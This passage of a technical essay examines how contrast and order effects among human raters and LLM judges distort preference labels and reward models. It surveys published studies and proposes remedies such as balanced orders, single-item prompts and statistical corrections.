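UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities such as truthfulness. For one of its training methods, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) treats an answer with an average score of 5 as good and pairs it with any answer at least two points lower. A contrast effect would rarely reverse a gap that wide, but it could lower an answer's score from 5 to 4 on one quality. That answer would no longer count as good, and if it was the only good one, the prompt would contribute no pairs. The effect would therefore change which prompts the model learns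 from more than which answers it learns to prefer.

Close pairs carry the opposite risk. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, ranks research reports by their scores and leaves out pairs more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, to keep the test difficult. With b = −0.1, a judge scoring such reports in a series would score two equally good reports five points apart if the report before one was 50 points better than the report before the other. Human annotators checked the test set's labels and discarded cases they couldn't agree on, which gives some protection.

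A fixed cut-off has the same weakness even when the rater sees both answers together. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score at least 55. A and B scored 52 and 42 when rated side by side after the excellent item, so the developer would discard both, although A is worth 60. The excellent item lowered both scores by the same amount, which left the difference between A and B unchanged but moved each answer relative to the cut-off.

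### Ratings of how much better one answer is

Many raters also say how strongly they prefer the winner. In *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's chatbot, raters chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Meta converted this rating into a *margin*, an extra gap that the reward model should leave between the two answers' scores. In one version, the four ratings gave margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner.

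A shift in the quality of both answers still cancels here, but raters may also compare one gap with the last. After a pair in which one answer was far better, a moderate gap could seem small, and a rater might choose "slightly better" instead of "better". The winner stays the same, but the margin falls from 2 to 1. If the reward model already scores the two answers two units apart, training pushes them further apart about half as strongly (0.27 instead of 0.50).

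Researchers may also use the strength of a preference to decide whether to include a pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Choices marked "slightly better" were especially unstable, so the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better". If raters judge the difference between two answers against the difference in the previous pair, the order of the pairs could change which ones are marked "much better" and therefore included in such a test.

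### Background contrast

Earlier items may also change what a rater cares about. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky called this effect *background contrast* in 1992. In their experiments, people first chose between products whose extra quality was either cheap or expensive, and then chose between two new products. Those who had first seen expensive quality were more willing to pay for it the second time, because the new price seemed reasonable by comparison.

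More accurate chatbot answers are often longer. Suppose answer A contains two more correct facts than answer B but is 200 words longer, or 100 words per extra fact. A seems concise to a rater if each extra fact took 300 words in the previous pairs, but padded if each took 20.

Suppose the rater values a fact at 10 points and normally deducts 0.08 points per word. A has two more facts and 200 more words than B, so it leads by 20 − 16 = 4 points. If the earlier pairs raise the deduction to 0.12 points per word, A trails by 4. Showing A and B side by side doesn't prevent this reversal, because the rater applies the higher deduction to both and A has more words. If this happens in many pairs, the reward model could learn the stronger dislike of length and apply it to answers that no rater has seen.

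Simonson and Tversky studied consumer choices. The closest evidence from reward learning concerns how researchers collect preferences, not the effect of earlier items. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes of a vehicle that gained points for coins and for reaching a goal and lost a point for each move. One route might collect more points in total while the other showed better decisions. Displaying extra calculations or training people to judge in a particular way changed which routes they preferred, though the points stayed the same. In some settings, rewording the question alone changed their preferences. People can therefore weigh the same outcomes differently depending on how researchers collect their preferences, but the study did not test this with chatbot answers.

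### Random order and systematic order

If answers appear in random order, contrast mostly adds noise. Suppose a developer builds pairs from separate scores, each answer follows a random item, and quality follows a bell curve. The share of pairs in which the worse answer wins because of context is then:

share reversed = arctan(|b|) / π

Context reverses 3.2% of pairs for b = −0.1 and 6.3% for b = −0.2. If the answers to one prompt vary only half as much as answers in general, as they might when they all come from one model, the share for b = −0.2 rises to 12.1%. The errors occur mainly in close pairs. With b = −0.2 and a standard deviation of 20 points, context reverses about 4% of pairs 10 points apart and 36% of pairs 2 points apart.

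More data reduces the influence of this noise, but not of an error that always favours the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this distinction for raters under stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If changes in raters' states are independent and centre on a stable preference, they average out. A lasting shift in one direction carries over into the reward model, even if the raters never influence each other. If raters also share the same conditions, their labels contain less independent information. The paper derives these effects and proposes a way to test them but does not measure them. The same reasoning applies to context items.

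The order in which a developer arranges the outputs can create such a lasting shift. Take two models whose answers average 60 and 40, with b = −0.2 and an overall average of 50:

| Order of the answers | Stronger model's average | Weaker model's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Sorted by model | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| Strictly alternating | 62 | 38 | 24 |

Sorting answers by model puts strong answers after strong ones and weak answers after weak ones, so contrast narrows the gap between the models' scores. Alternating between models widens it. If the developer turns the sorted scores into pairs, the weaker model gains an average of four points on the stronger one, and the reward model may learn to reward features of the weaker model's style that had nothing to do with the raters' preferences. An assimilation effect would instead widen the gap when answers are sorted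 and narrow it when they alternate.

Sorting by prompt type does less harm to a model trained on pairs. Raters may score all the poems harshly because they come after excellent code, but each training pair compares two poems written for the same prompt. Background contrast could still matter, since a block of prompts with short answers might make raters less tolerant of length in the next block.

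Standards can also change between labelling sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items from research papers they found annoying. One annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. Because the items were in random order, the rise affected all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the rates themselves. If the annotator had labelled older papers in the first batch and newer ones in the second, the change would have looked like a difference between the papers.

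### How developers have collected comparisons

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Ranking partly protects against context effects. In range-frequency theory, a better answer always has higher range and rank values than a worse one in the same set, so the other answers can change its score but not its place. However, pairs from one ranking share errors. Misplacing one of nine answers can make up to eight of the 36 pairs wrong. OpenAI found that mixing these related pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI processed all pairs from a prompt together.

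Meta collected the *Llama 2* preferences in successive batches. Annotators wrote fairly simple prompts for the first model and more complex ones later. As a model improves between rounds, raters see each answer alongside better ones. With b = −0.2, an answer worth 60 scores 60 when the previous answers average 50, but only 55 when they average 75. The choice between two answers in the same round may not change, but an answer that passed a cut-off in the first round could fail in the last. Ratings of how strongly people prefer an answer are also hard to compare across rounds. If raters say "significantly better" less often, the answers may be more alike, the prompts may be harder to judge, or raters may have raised their standards.

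More recent pipelines often use a judge model to compare responses during the chatbot's training, and NVIDIA has used three different arrangements in less than a year. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chatbot writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours. The judge reads two responses at a time and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. A response's basic reward is the average of its scores from the two comparisons.

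Training on a judge's scores doesn't have the protection against contrast effects that a pairwise comparison has, because each response is scored next to different neighbours. Suppose the average response is worth 3 and the judge has a contrast effect of b = −0.2, so a response loses 0.2 points for each point its neighbours average above 3 and gains 0.2 for each point they average below it. A response worth 3.5 between two neighbours worth 4.5 would score 3.2. One worth 3.3 between two neighbours worth 2 would score 3.5, so training would favour the worse response. The neighbours are other attempts by the same chatbot, so over many prompts this should add noise rather than a consistent bias.

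The ring's rules also create a small contrast effect. When two neighbours receive the same helpfulness score, the judge's ranking raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, each by half a point for the weakest preference. A response that scores 4 therefore receives 4.5 next to a slightly worse response and 3.5 next to a slightly better one, even if the judge is unbiased.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of responses instead. With 16 responses, each would be compared with 15 others, and any two would have 14 of those in common. A contrast effect of −0.2 would then widen the gap between their scores by only about 1% and wouldn't change their order.

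In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge compares every response to a prompt with the same response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it. If this comparison shifts all their scores equally, the shift cancels when training compares the responses with each other. Background contrast would not cancel, because it could affect every prompt in the same way. If Gemma's responses were usually long, for example, the judge might assess length differently throughout, and the error would always be in the same direction.

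Other developers combine separate scores with comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a search system in which annotators first score each response alone for requirements such as safety and factual grounding, then compare the responses side by side for overall preference. Contrast effects are a greater risk in the first step than in the second, although a low score in the first step could also influence the comparison.

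### Context that the reward model never sees

A reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but usually not the items the rater saw earlier. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a choice but isn't in the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the day of the week.

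They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on enough comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the average chance that an answer beats another one across all alternatives and hidden contexts. The count depends on how often an answer wins, not on how much better it is when it wins.

The mix of earlier items can change which of two answers a reward model ranks higher. Suppose a plain answer always seems worth 60 to a rater, while a witty answer seems worth 55 after other witty answers and 85 after dry ones. If two-thirds of the comparisons between the two follow witty answers, the witty answer seems worth 65 on average, more than the plain one. But it loses two-thirds of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. If two-thirds of the comparisons followed dry answers instead, the reward model would rank the same witty answer higher.

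The result also shows that hidden context does not distort the ranking if the shifts it causes are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution has no unusual gaps. The reward model then ranks answers by their average value. A shift that is identical for both answers in a pair is also harmless. The witty answer meets neither condition, because context affects it but not the other answer.

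Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in real reward models, using a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data doesn't include which instruction applied to each pair. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The reward model trained on harmlessness alone gave the harmful response the higher score for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained on both for 25.1%, and the one trained on helpfulness alone for 52.4%.

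They also trained models that predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. By one measure, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Hidden context can therefore have a measurable effect on a trained model. But the quality of the previous answer probably has a much weaker influence than two opposing instructions.

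Developers who pool data from several sources add more hidden context. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train language models, notes that Meta trained Llama 2 on a mix of its own preference data and public data from Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford and others. If these collections used different interfaces and item orders, the reward model had to fit them all with one set of rewards.

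### The layout of the task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the way people label data changes the model trained on it. They randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts and asked them whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. One layout showed both questions on a single screen. Two used a separate screen for each question, in opposite orders. In the last two, people answered one question for all of their tweets before starting the other.

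For the same 3,000 tweets, the share labeled "hate speech" ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labeled "offensive" ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. When people went through all their tweets twice, they labeled 59.0% "offensive" if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second, a drop that fatigue could explain.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout. The average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Predictions also differed between models trained on different layouts, with agreement of 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech, where 1 is perfect agreement.

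Some of this disagreement may come from the annotators, who were different for each layout. If models had learned a standard specific to each layout, they should have done best on test labels from the same layout, but they did not. The study also used classifiers, not reward models, and varied the questions and screens but not the quality of earlier tweets. It shows that labelling procedures can affect a trained model, but not that contrast effects do.

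### Preferences that the procedure produces

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters sometimes have no opinion until someone asks, and may then form one from whatever seems important at that moment. In that case, a better order can't recover the original preference, because there wasn't one. The arithmetic so far doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the rater has a true opinion of each answer, which context then distorts.

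One annotator rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. Another annotator rated two descriptions of how to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although the descriptions differed only in wording. The same person's ratings of very similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in another.

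Some of these changes could be contrast effects, since raters see other answers before they rate an item again. Others could come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues compared repeated and reworded items, not items with different predecessors, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the changes are contrast effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent ratings can still have value. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. This works best when the training data covers a fair mix of contexts. If a developer always shows B after excellent answers, the 75% partly reflects the order in which the answers were shown. Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from others. In one of the datasets, they gave lower harm ratings, and removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.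 It is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

Raters may not notice when a recorded preference isn't their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the next page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants detected only 9% of these swaps and often praised the answer they had turned down. Asking raters to confirm or explain their labels may therefore catch few errors caused by context.

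### What happens to a reward model with wrong labels

Wu also measured how much wrong labels harm reward models by training them on a public preference dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. With random swaps, the average gap between the rewards for better and worse answers halved when 16% of the training labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion.

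By the formula for random order, contrast would reverse 3% to 12% of pairs built from separate scores in the examples above, which is below both figures. It should reverse far fewer in side-by-side comparisons. But contrast mainly affects close pairs, which matter more. The reward signal almost vanished in both models when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, but it stayed mostly intact when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu's test is harsher than contrast in random order because it reversed all of the closest pairs, while random context would reverse at most about half. A systematic order could come closer to Wu's test by pushing many close pairs in the same direction.

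Wrong labels also made the small model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped.

No published experiment appears to have compared reward models trained on the same pairs labelled in different orders. The cancelling argument and the figures for rings, sorted batches and improving rounds are derived from the one-line model. Researchers have measured how random swaps, conflicting instructions and different screen layouts affect trained models, but not how the previous answer's quality affects them.

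A developer could run the missing experiment by having raters judge the same pairs twice, once after strong answers and once after weak ones, and training a reward model on each set of labels. The developer should compare the models' rewards as well as their accuracy, because two models could be similarly accurate but score answers differently. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points, but it changed which answer the model preferred in 11% of pairs.

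## Designs and corrections that reduce the effect

A developer can reduce sequence effects without first measuring how they change a reward model. Some remedies keep earlier items from influencing a score, and others let the errors cancel or remove them afterwards. Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies, so several estimates here come from simulations or the one-line model.

### A separate order for each rater

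The easiest remedy is to give every rater a different random order. Mathur and colleagues recommend this for crowdsourced ratings, because the raters' errors are then independent and averaging reduces them. Suppose the quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 20 points and b is −0.1. The previous output typically moves a score by about two points. The average of ten raters is still off by about two points if they all see the same order, but typically by only 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, if each sees a different one.

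Shuffling takes almost no effort, but it leaves each score as inaccurate as before, so it doesn't help an output that only one person rates. Mathur and colleagues did not test their recommendation. The closest evidence is Radbruch and Schiprowski's simulation of how much the quality of the previous candidates would affect admission and hiring decisions if each candidate had more independent assessments. Increasing the number of assessments per candidate from three to about ten halved the effect.

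That slow improvement is roughly what averaging should produce. In the simulation, each candidate had one assessment that no previous candidate influenced, so the number of affected assessments rose from two to nine. By the square-root rule, the error should fall to √(2/9), or 47%, of its original size.

Ten interviews per candidate would be very expensive, so Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest collecting extra assessments only for doubtful cases. An organisation could flag a candidate when the deciding vote comes from an interviewer who has just seen someone unusually strong or weak. Likewise, a developer with a cut-off of 55 could get a second rating for an answer that scored 53 right after a superb answer, but not for one that scored 30. This is only a proposal, and its cost depends on how many cases the rule flags.

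### Balanced orders

Random orders are balanced only on average. In *Pearmut*, a paper on an open-source tool for rating translations, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn that under random assignment, a pessimistic rater may happen to see one model more often than the others. Similarly, one system may happen to follow the strongest system more often than other systems do, especially when there are few raters.

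With four systems, A to D, four orders are enough to prevent this:

| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every system appears once in each position and directly follows every other system once. System A, for example, follows C for the second rater, B for the third and D for the fourth.

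Suppose the systems' outputs deserve average scores of 70, 55, 45 and 30, and b is −0.1. If all raters used the first order, B would lose two points by following A, and C would gain two by following D, so the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 6. With all four orders, the gap would be 10.25 points. Every other gap would also grow by 2.5%, because a strong system never follows itself and so follows slightly weaker outputs on average, but the ranking of the systems would stay correct.

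The square balances only the item directly before each output. A and C are never two places apart, for example, so some imbalance remains if raters also remember the output before last. The square also corrects only the systems' averages, not the scores of individual outputs. A rater who scores many prompts should switch between the four orders at random, because repeating the first order would place A right after C at the start of every new prompt.

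The number of raters needs to be a multiple of four, and the balance is lost if one drops out. With three systems, the same balance requires all six possible orders. Zouhar and Kocmi's tool lets researchers fix each rater's items and order in advance, and five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a basic rating task with it.

The tool can also save money by showing raters the best-performing systems more often. If there is a contrast effect, this would lower later scores, because raters would see each output among stronger ones. A developer who uses this option should compare systems using ratings from the same stage of the study.

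Another way to choose an order is to keep similar items apart. In the grant interviews, a candidate's vote depended more on the previous candidate when the two were alike. Radbruch and Schiprowski therefore simulated a procedure that starts with a random candidate and repeatedly adds the one whose similarity to the last candidate is lowest relative to their similarity to the candidate before that. This reduced the influence of the previous vote by about 40% when they measured similarity on all four characteristics, and by about 20% when they used gender alone.

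The simulation assumes that similarity itself strengthens the effect and that interviewers would react in the same way to the new order. The equivalent for chatbot answers would be to alternate between kinds of task. But if poems always followed code and the code answers were usually better, contrast would lower the poems' scores. Shuffling which kinds of task follow one another avoids this.

### Reference items and practice

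In the MUSHRA audio test, listeners score several versions of a recording on one screen. One version is an unmarked copy of the original, and at least one other is deliberately degraded. Every listener therefore hears a similar best and worst version, whichever systems are in the test.

Fixed reference items stabilise the range of quality that raters see, but not the rank of each item within it, so range-frequency theory predicts that some contrast will remain. Lechler and Balić found that a better low-quality example lowers the other scores, so the references also have to stay the same from test to test. Each reference item takes up rating time.

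Fasold and colleagues tested a similar idea with handball coaches who scored videos from a talent test for children. Each of the 56 coaches in the analysis graded 20 performances in a separate random order. About half of them first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test, which took less than two minutes. The table shows how many of their grades were at either end of the scale, from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst).

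| Task and position in the series | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dribbling, first ten videos | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Dribbling, last ten videos | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Gymnastics, first ten videos | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Gymnastics, last ten videos | 10.8% | 6.9% |

Without the examples, coaches avoided extreme grades early in the series, but with the examples they used such grades about equally often throughout. This result is based on small numbers, since the first row compares 11 extreme grades with 2. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades, the early avoidance disappeared in gymnastics but not in dribbling.

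The experiment tested a position bias, not a contrast effect. It shows that examples can make raters less cautious at the start, but not that they make raters less sensitive to the previous performance.

Starting with practice items whose scores don't count might reduce the effect, since the previous candidate influenced interviewers most early in a series. No study described here has tested this. The practice items should have about the same mix of good and poor answers as the real task, because an unusually good set would lower the scores that follow.

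### Breaks, revision and side-by-side rating

In the grant interviews, the contrast effect was weaker after longer breaks, and about half as large after an hour. But this evidence is observational, because the interviewers' timetable set the breaks. Waiting an hour between chatbot answers would also stretch 100 ratings over more than two working weeks. Breaks are more practical between blocks of work, such as when raters switch from one model's outputs to another's.

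If raters can revise earlier scores, they could correct cautious scores from the start of a series once they have seen the full range. The grant interviewers could revise their ratings until they had seen everyone, but their ratings still showed contrast with the previous candidate.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) notes that letting raters revise earlier scores gives them more to remember and compare. It also lets a biased judge help a favourite by lowering the scores of strong rivals.

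A more radical option is to collect scores only after the whole series has been seen. Fasold and colleagues report an earlier experiment on oral examinations in which examiners who graded this way no longer avoided extreme grades for the first students. The method works only for short series, because examiners have to remember everyone. They may also remember the first and last students best, which could introduce a new position bias.

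Side-by-side rating removes shifts that affect both answers equally, but it doesn't remove background contrast. Each answer can be shown first equally often without adding comparisons if half of the raters see each order. Having every rater see each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

### Telling raters about the effect

Radbruch and Schiprowski tested whether a warning helps. In the second half of the 2022/23 season, the grant programme changed the briefing that interviewers received before each workshop to explain the contrast effect, summarise the researchers' findings and suggest ways to counteract the effect. Nothing else about the admission process changed at the same time.

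The warning had no detectable benefit. Before the change, a yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of one by 5.4 percentage points. After the change, the drop was 2.7 points larger, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.8 points larger to 2.4 points smaller.

Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude from a simple before-and-after comparison that the warning did not halve the effect. But when they also used earlier years to allow for seasonal differences, the interval ran from an effect about 7 points larger to one almost 5 points smaller, so a substantial improvement remains possible. Neither comparison suggests that the warning helped. The warning was brief, however, and a longer training programme with feedback on each interviewer's own scores might work better.

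### Votes and recalibration for LLM judges

An LLM judge can score the same batch in several orders, and the developer can keep the most common verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar tested this with the five smaller models on harmful comments and science answers. They measured how many decisions still differed when an item moved to a batch with other neighbours:

| Orders per batch | Cost relative to one order | Share of flips that remain |
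|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 times | 71–76% |
| 5 | 5 times | 60–69% |
| 9 | 9 times | 52–60% |

Voting across nine orders of the same batch lowered Qwen3-4B's flip rate on harmful comments from 13.3% to 6.9%. The vote can't remove the part of the effect that comes from which items are in the batch, because reordering doesn't change them. Xie and Alanwar estimate that even with an unlimited number of orders, 4.5 to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between batches.

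Averaging the model's probabilities over the nine orders worked little better than taking a majority vote, leaving 49 to 60% of the flips. This was despite averaging taking into account how close each verdict was, which a majority vote ignores.

Putting each item in several different batches also averages out the effect of which neighbours it has. The majority verdict from fifteen batches still differed from the verdict the item received alone in 12.6% of cases, compared with 16.0% for a single batch. Most of the disagreement with the solo verdicts is therefore systematic, and more votes would not remove it.

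If a model is stricter or more lenient overall when it rates items in batches, this can be corrected by moving the cut-off so that it accepts as many items as it does with single prompts. For harmful comments, this roughly halved the disagreement for two models, Gemma-4 and Granite. Across all five models and both tasks, it only reduced the disagreement from 12.6% to 10.4%. Moving the cut-off can't correct the errors when a model scores one comment in a batch too high and another too low.

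### One item per prompt

Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time, each in a fresh prompt. Repeating the instructions in every prompt adds cost, but a *cached prefix* avoids much of it. The instructions have to come first in the prompt so that the provider can store its processing of them and charge less for later prompts that begin with the same text.

Let S be the number of tokens (word pieces) in the instructions, L the number in each item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token relative to a normal one. The input cost per item, in normal-priced tokens, is:

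one item per prompt, with cache = c × S + L

batch, without cache = S / k + L

batch, with cache = c × S / k + L

The table gives the costs for instructions of 5,000 tokens and items of 200, with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Batches of 5 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, without cache | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| One item per prompt, with cache | 700 | 700 |
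| Batch, without cache | 1,200 | 400 |
| Batch, with cache | 300 | 220 |

With caching, single-item prompts cost less than uncached batches of k items when cached tokens cost less than 1/k of the normal price. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, single-item prompts are cheaper than uncached batches of fewer than ten items. They always cost more than cached batches unless cached tokens are free, which is nearly the case for developers who run the model on their own hardware.

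The formula leaves out the judge's output and the one-time cost of filling the cache. Xie and Alanwar also note that commercial providers cache only prefixes above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. Short instructions may therefore not be cached, but repeating them costs little.

Judging each item alone removes the influence of neighbouring items but not other sources of instability. Rewording the instructions still changed 3 to 8% of single-item verdicts on the two harder tasks. Single-item verdicts also aren't always more accurate. When they disagreed with the majority verdict from fifteen batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. A developer who needs the most accurate verdicts should check both methods against human labels.

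Developers who control the model's software can put many items in one prompt but block the model from looking at any text except the shared instructions and the item it is judging. They must also hide its earlier verdicts and prevent the item's place in the list from affecting how the model processes it. This keeps the items separate without repeating the instructions, but most users of commercial models can't change the software this way.

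### A scored example in the prompt

A judge that sees one item at a time can compare it only with the instructions and its training. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether adding a scored example helps. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, where a judge scores each of four responses separately, from 1 to 10, and should give the best one the highest score. Before each question, they added a different question with one response and the score the judge had given it.

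Without an example, GPT-5.4 picked the best response for 71.7% of questions. It did so for 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a poor one. An example from another category, such as a mathematics answer before a safety question, worked as well as a good one from the same category. The example therefore seems to help the judge use the scale rather than teach it what a good answer to that type of question looks like.

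Averaging eight scores for each response helped much more, raising accuracy to 81.5% at about five times the cost. Adding a poor example as well raised accuracy only to 81.7%. Averaging helped partly by reducing ties, which Lail and Markham counted as errors, from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%.

The test measured whether the judge picked the right response, so it could miss changes in the judge's scores across contexts. All four responses to a question followed the same example, and a shift that affected them equally would not change their ranking. A developer who compares scores with a fixed cut-off should keep the same example in every prompt, because an example that changes becomes another context item, and its score could act as an anchor.

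### Subtracting the estimated effect

If the ratings already exist, a developer who knows b can rearrange the one-line model to remove the estimated effect:

corrected score = score − b × (quality of previous item − average quality)

With b = −0.1 and an average quality of 50, an answer that scored 56 after one of quality 90 gets a corrected score of 56 + 0.1 × 40 = 60. The correction needs no new ratings if the developer already has a separate measure of each answer's quality. However, it is derived from the model, and none of the studies described here has tested it on ratings of AI outputs.

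A noisy measure of the previous item's quality can cancel the benefit of the correction. Suppose true quality and the noise in its measurement each have a standard deviation of 20 points. With b = −0.1, context moves scores by about two points, but the noise makes the correction wrong by about two points, so the corrected scores are no more accurate than the original ones. Applying half the correction reduces the typical error to 1.4 points. A regression on the noisy measure would estimate b as −0.05, so the developer should use that estimate with the same measure rather than a larger b from a more precise study.

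The correction also adds error when b is a statistical artefact. If each rater gave ten scores and the analyst subtracted each rater's average, b would be about −0.11 even if no item influenced another. The correction would then raise an answer that deserved 60 and followed one of quality 90 to 64.4, creating an assimilation effect.

Using a single value of b can also correct some scores too much and others too little. In grant interviews, the previous candidate's influence faded as the series went on, so an adjustment based on the average influence would be too small for early candidates and too large for late ones. If small quality gaps cause assimilation and large ones cause contrast, a single b could even move some scores in the wrong direction.

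A developer can test the correction by estimating b from half the raters and applying it to the other half's scores. If it works, the previous item should no longer predict the corrected scores, and they should agree better with ratings from people who saw the outputs in other orders. If agreement falls, the uncorrected scores are safer to use.

### Rebuilding the ranking

Wang and Pananjady developed a correction for raters who learn what counts as good as they go. Their model assumes that raters have no standards at the start and judge each item by its rank among those seen so far:

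score = r / (t + 1) + noise

Here t is the item's position in the series, and r is its rank among the first t items, where 1 is the worst. Scores run from 0 to 1. The first item always gets 1/2, apart from noise, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better.

Wang and Pananjady prove that these scores minimise the average squared error in predicting each item's final rank if every order is equally likely and the rater can compare items perfectly. Even a careful rater without prior standards can therefore give misleading scores.

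Suppose the true ranks of five items, in order of appearance, are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, where 5 is the best. Without noise, their scores are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33. The last item is better than the first but gets a lower score, because it follows three stronger ones.

The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For each item, the algorithm multiplies the score by t + 1, rounds the result to the nearest possible rank and inserts the item at that rank. In the example, the last item gives 0.33 × 6 ≈ 2, so the algorithm puts it second from the bottom, and the final ranking is correct. The procedure is fast even for long series, but it produces a ranking, not corrected scores.

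Wang and Pananjady also prove that if the order is random and the noise never exceeds δ, the average distance between an item's true place and the algorithm's estimate, as a share of the list's length, is at most a constant times δ. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor when the noise is small and the series is long. Sorting by the original scores can do much worse. The first item's score is always near the middle, so its place may be far off even if the noise is tiny.

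The guarantee holds only if the model is right. The model assumes that raters compare each item correctly with all the earlier ones and that their earlier scores don't affect their later ones. It also doesn't account for the order of the earlier items, so the algorithm can't correct any extra influence of the most recent one.

Wang and Pananjady tested the model with online workers who saw circles of different sizes one at a time. The workers knew how many circles to expect and estimated which tenth of the whole set each one belonged to. They earned more for accurate answers and could not go back.

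In one experiment, 50 workers each saw ten circles. Half saw five small circles followed by five large ones, while the others saw the same five large circles twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the last five circles scored 8.99 on average after small ones and 6.78 after large ones. This is a clear contrast effect, though part of the difference was accurate, because the large circles did rank higher in a set that contained small ones.

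In another experiment, 50 workers saw the order from the example, with the second-smallest circle last. Afterwards, 25 of them correctly recalled that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had scored it lower. Asking raters to compare two items directly can therefore reveal mistakes that can't be seen from their scores alone.

The algorithm needed an adjustment to work on these data because the workers started with some standards. They had seen example shapes in the instructions and could guess that no circle would be larger than the screen. Wang and Pananjady represent this knowledge as a number of imaginary earlier items, n₀, so the expected score becomes r / (n₀ + t + 1). The larger n₀ is, the less the algorithm changes the ranking.

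The algorithm ranked the ten circles more accurately than the original scores did when it used five or ten imaginary items, but it overcorrected when it used none. In a third experiment, 240 workers saw five circles in all 120 possible orders. The original scores already ranked the circles well, and the algorithm made the ranking worse, especially when n₀ was small. This failure is important because short series in random order are a common way to collect ratings.

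Choosing n₀ is the main practical difficulty. Wang and Pananjady could compare several values because they knew the true sizes of the circles. For real tasks, they suggest testing values on practice data with known answers, or choosing the value that makes two raters' corrected rankings agree best. The second method seems risky if both raters saw the items in the same order, because shared mistakes could also make their rankings agree. Raters who saw the items in different orders would give a better test.

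Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking to supplement the scores rather than replace them. If the algorithm moves an output far from its original rank, a developer could have someone rate that output again.

### A short audit

An evaluator can check for sequence effects before choosing a remedy. For an LLM judge that works in batches, the audit could take a sample of about 1,000 outputs and proceed as follows:

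1. Score every output alone several times and average the scores to measure its quality.
2. Shuffle the outputs into new batches at least twice, and record the share of decisions that differ between the shuffles.
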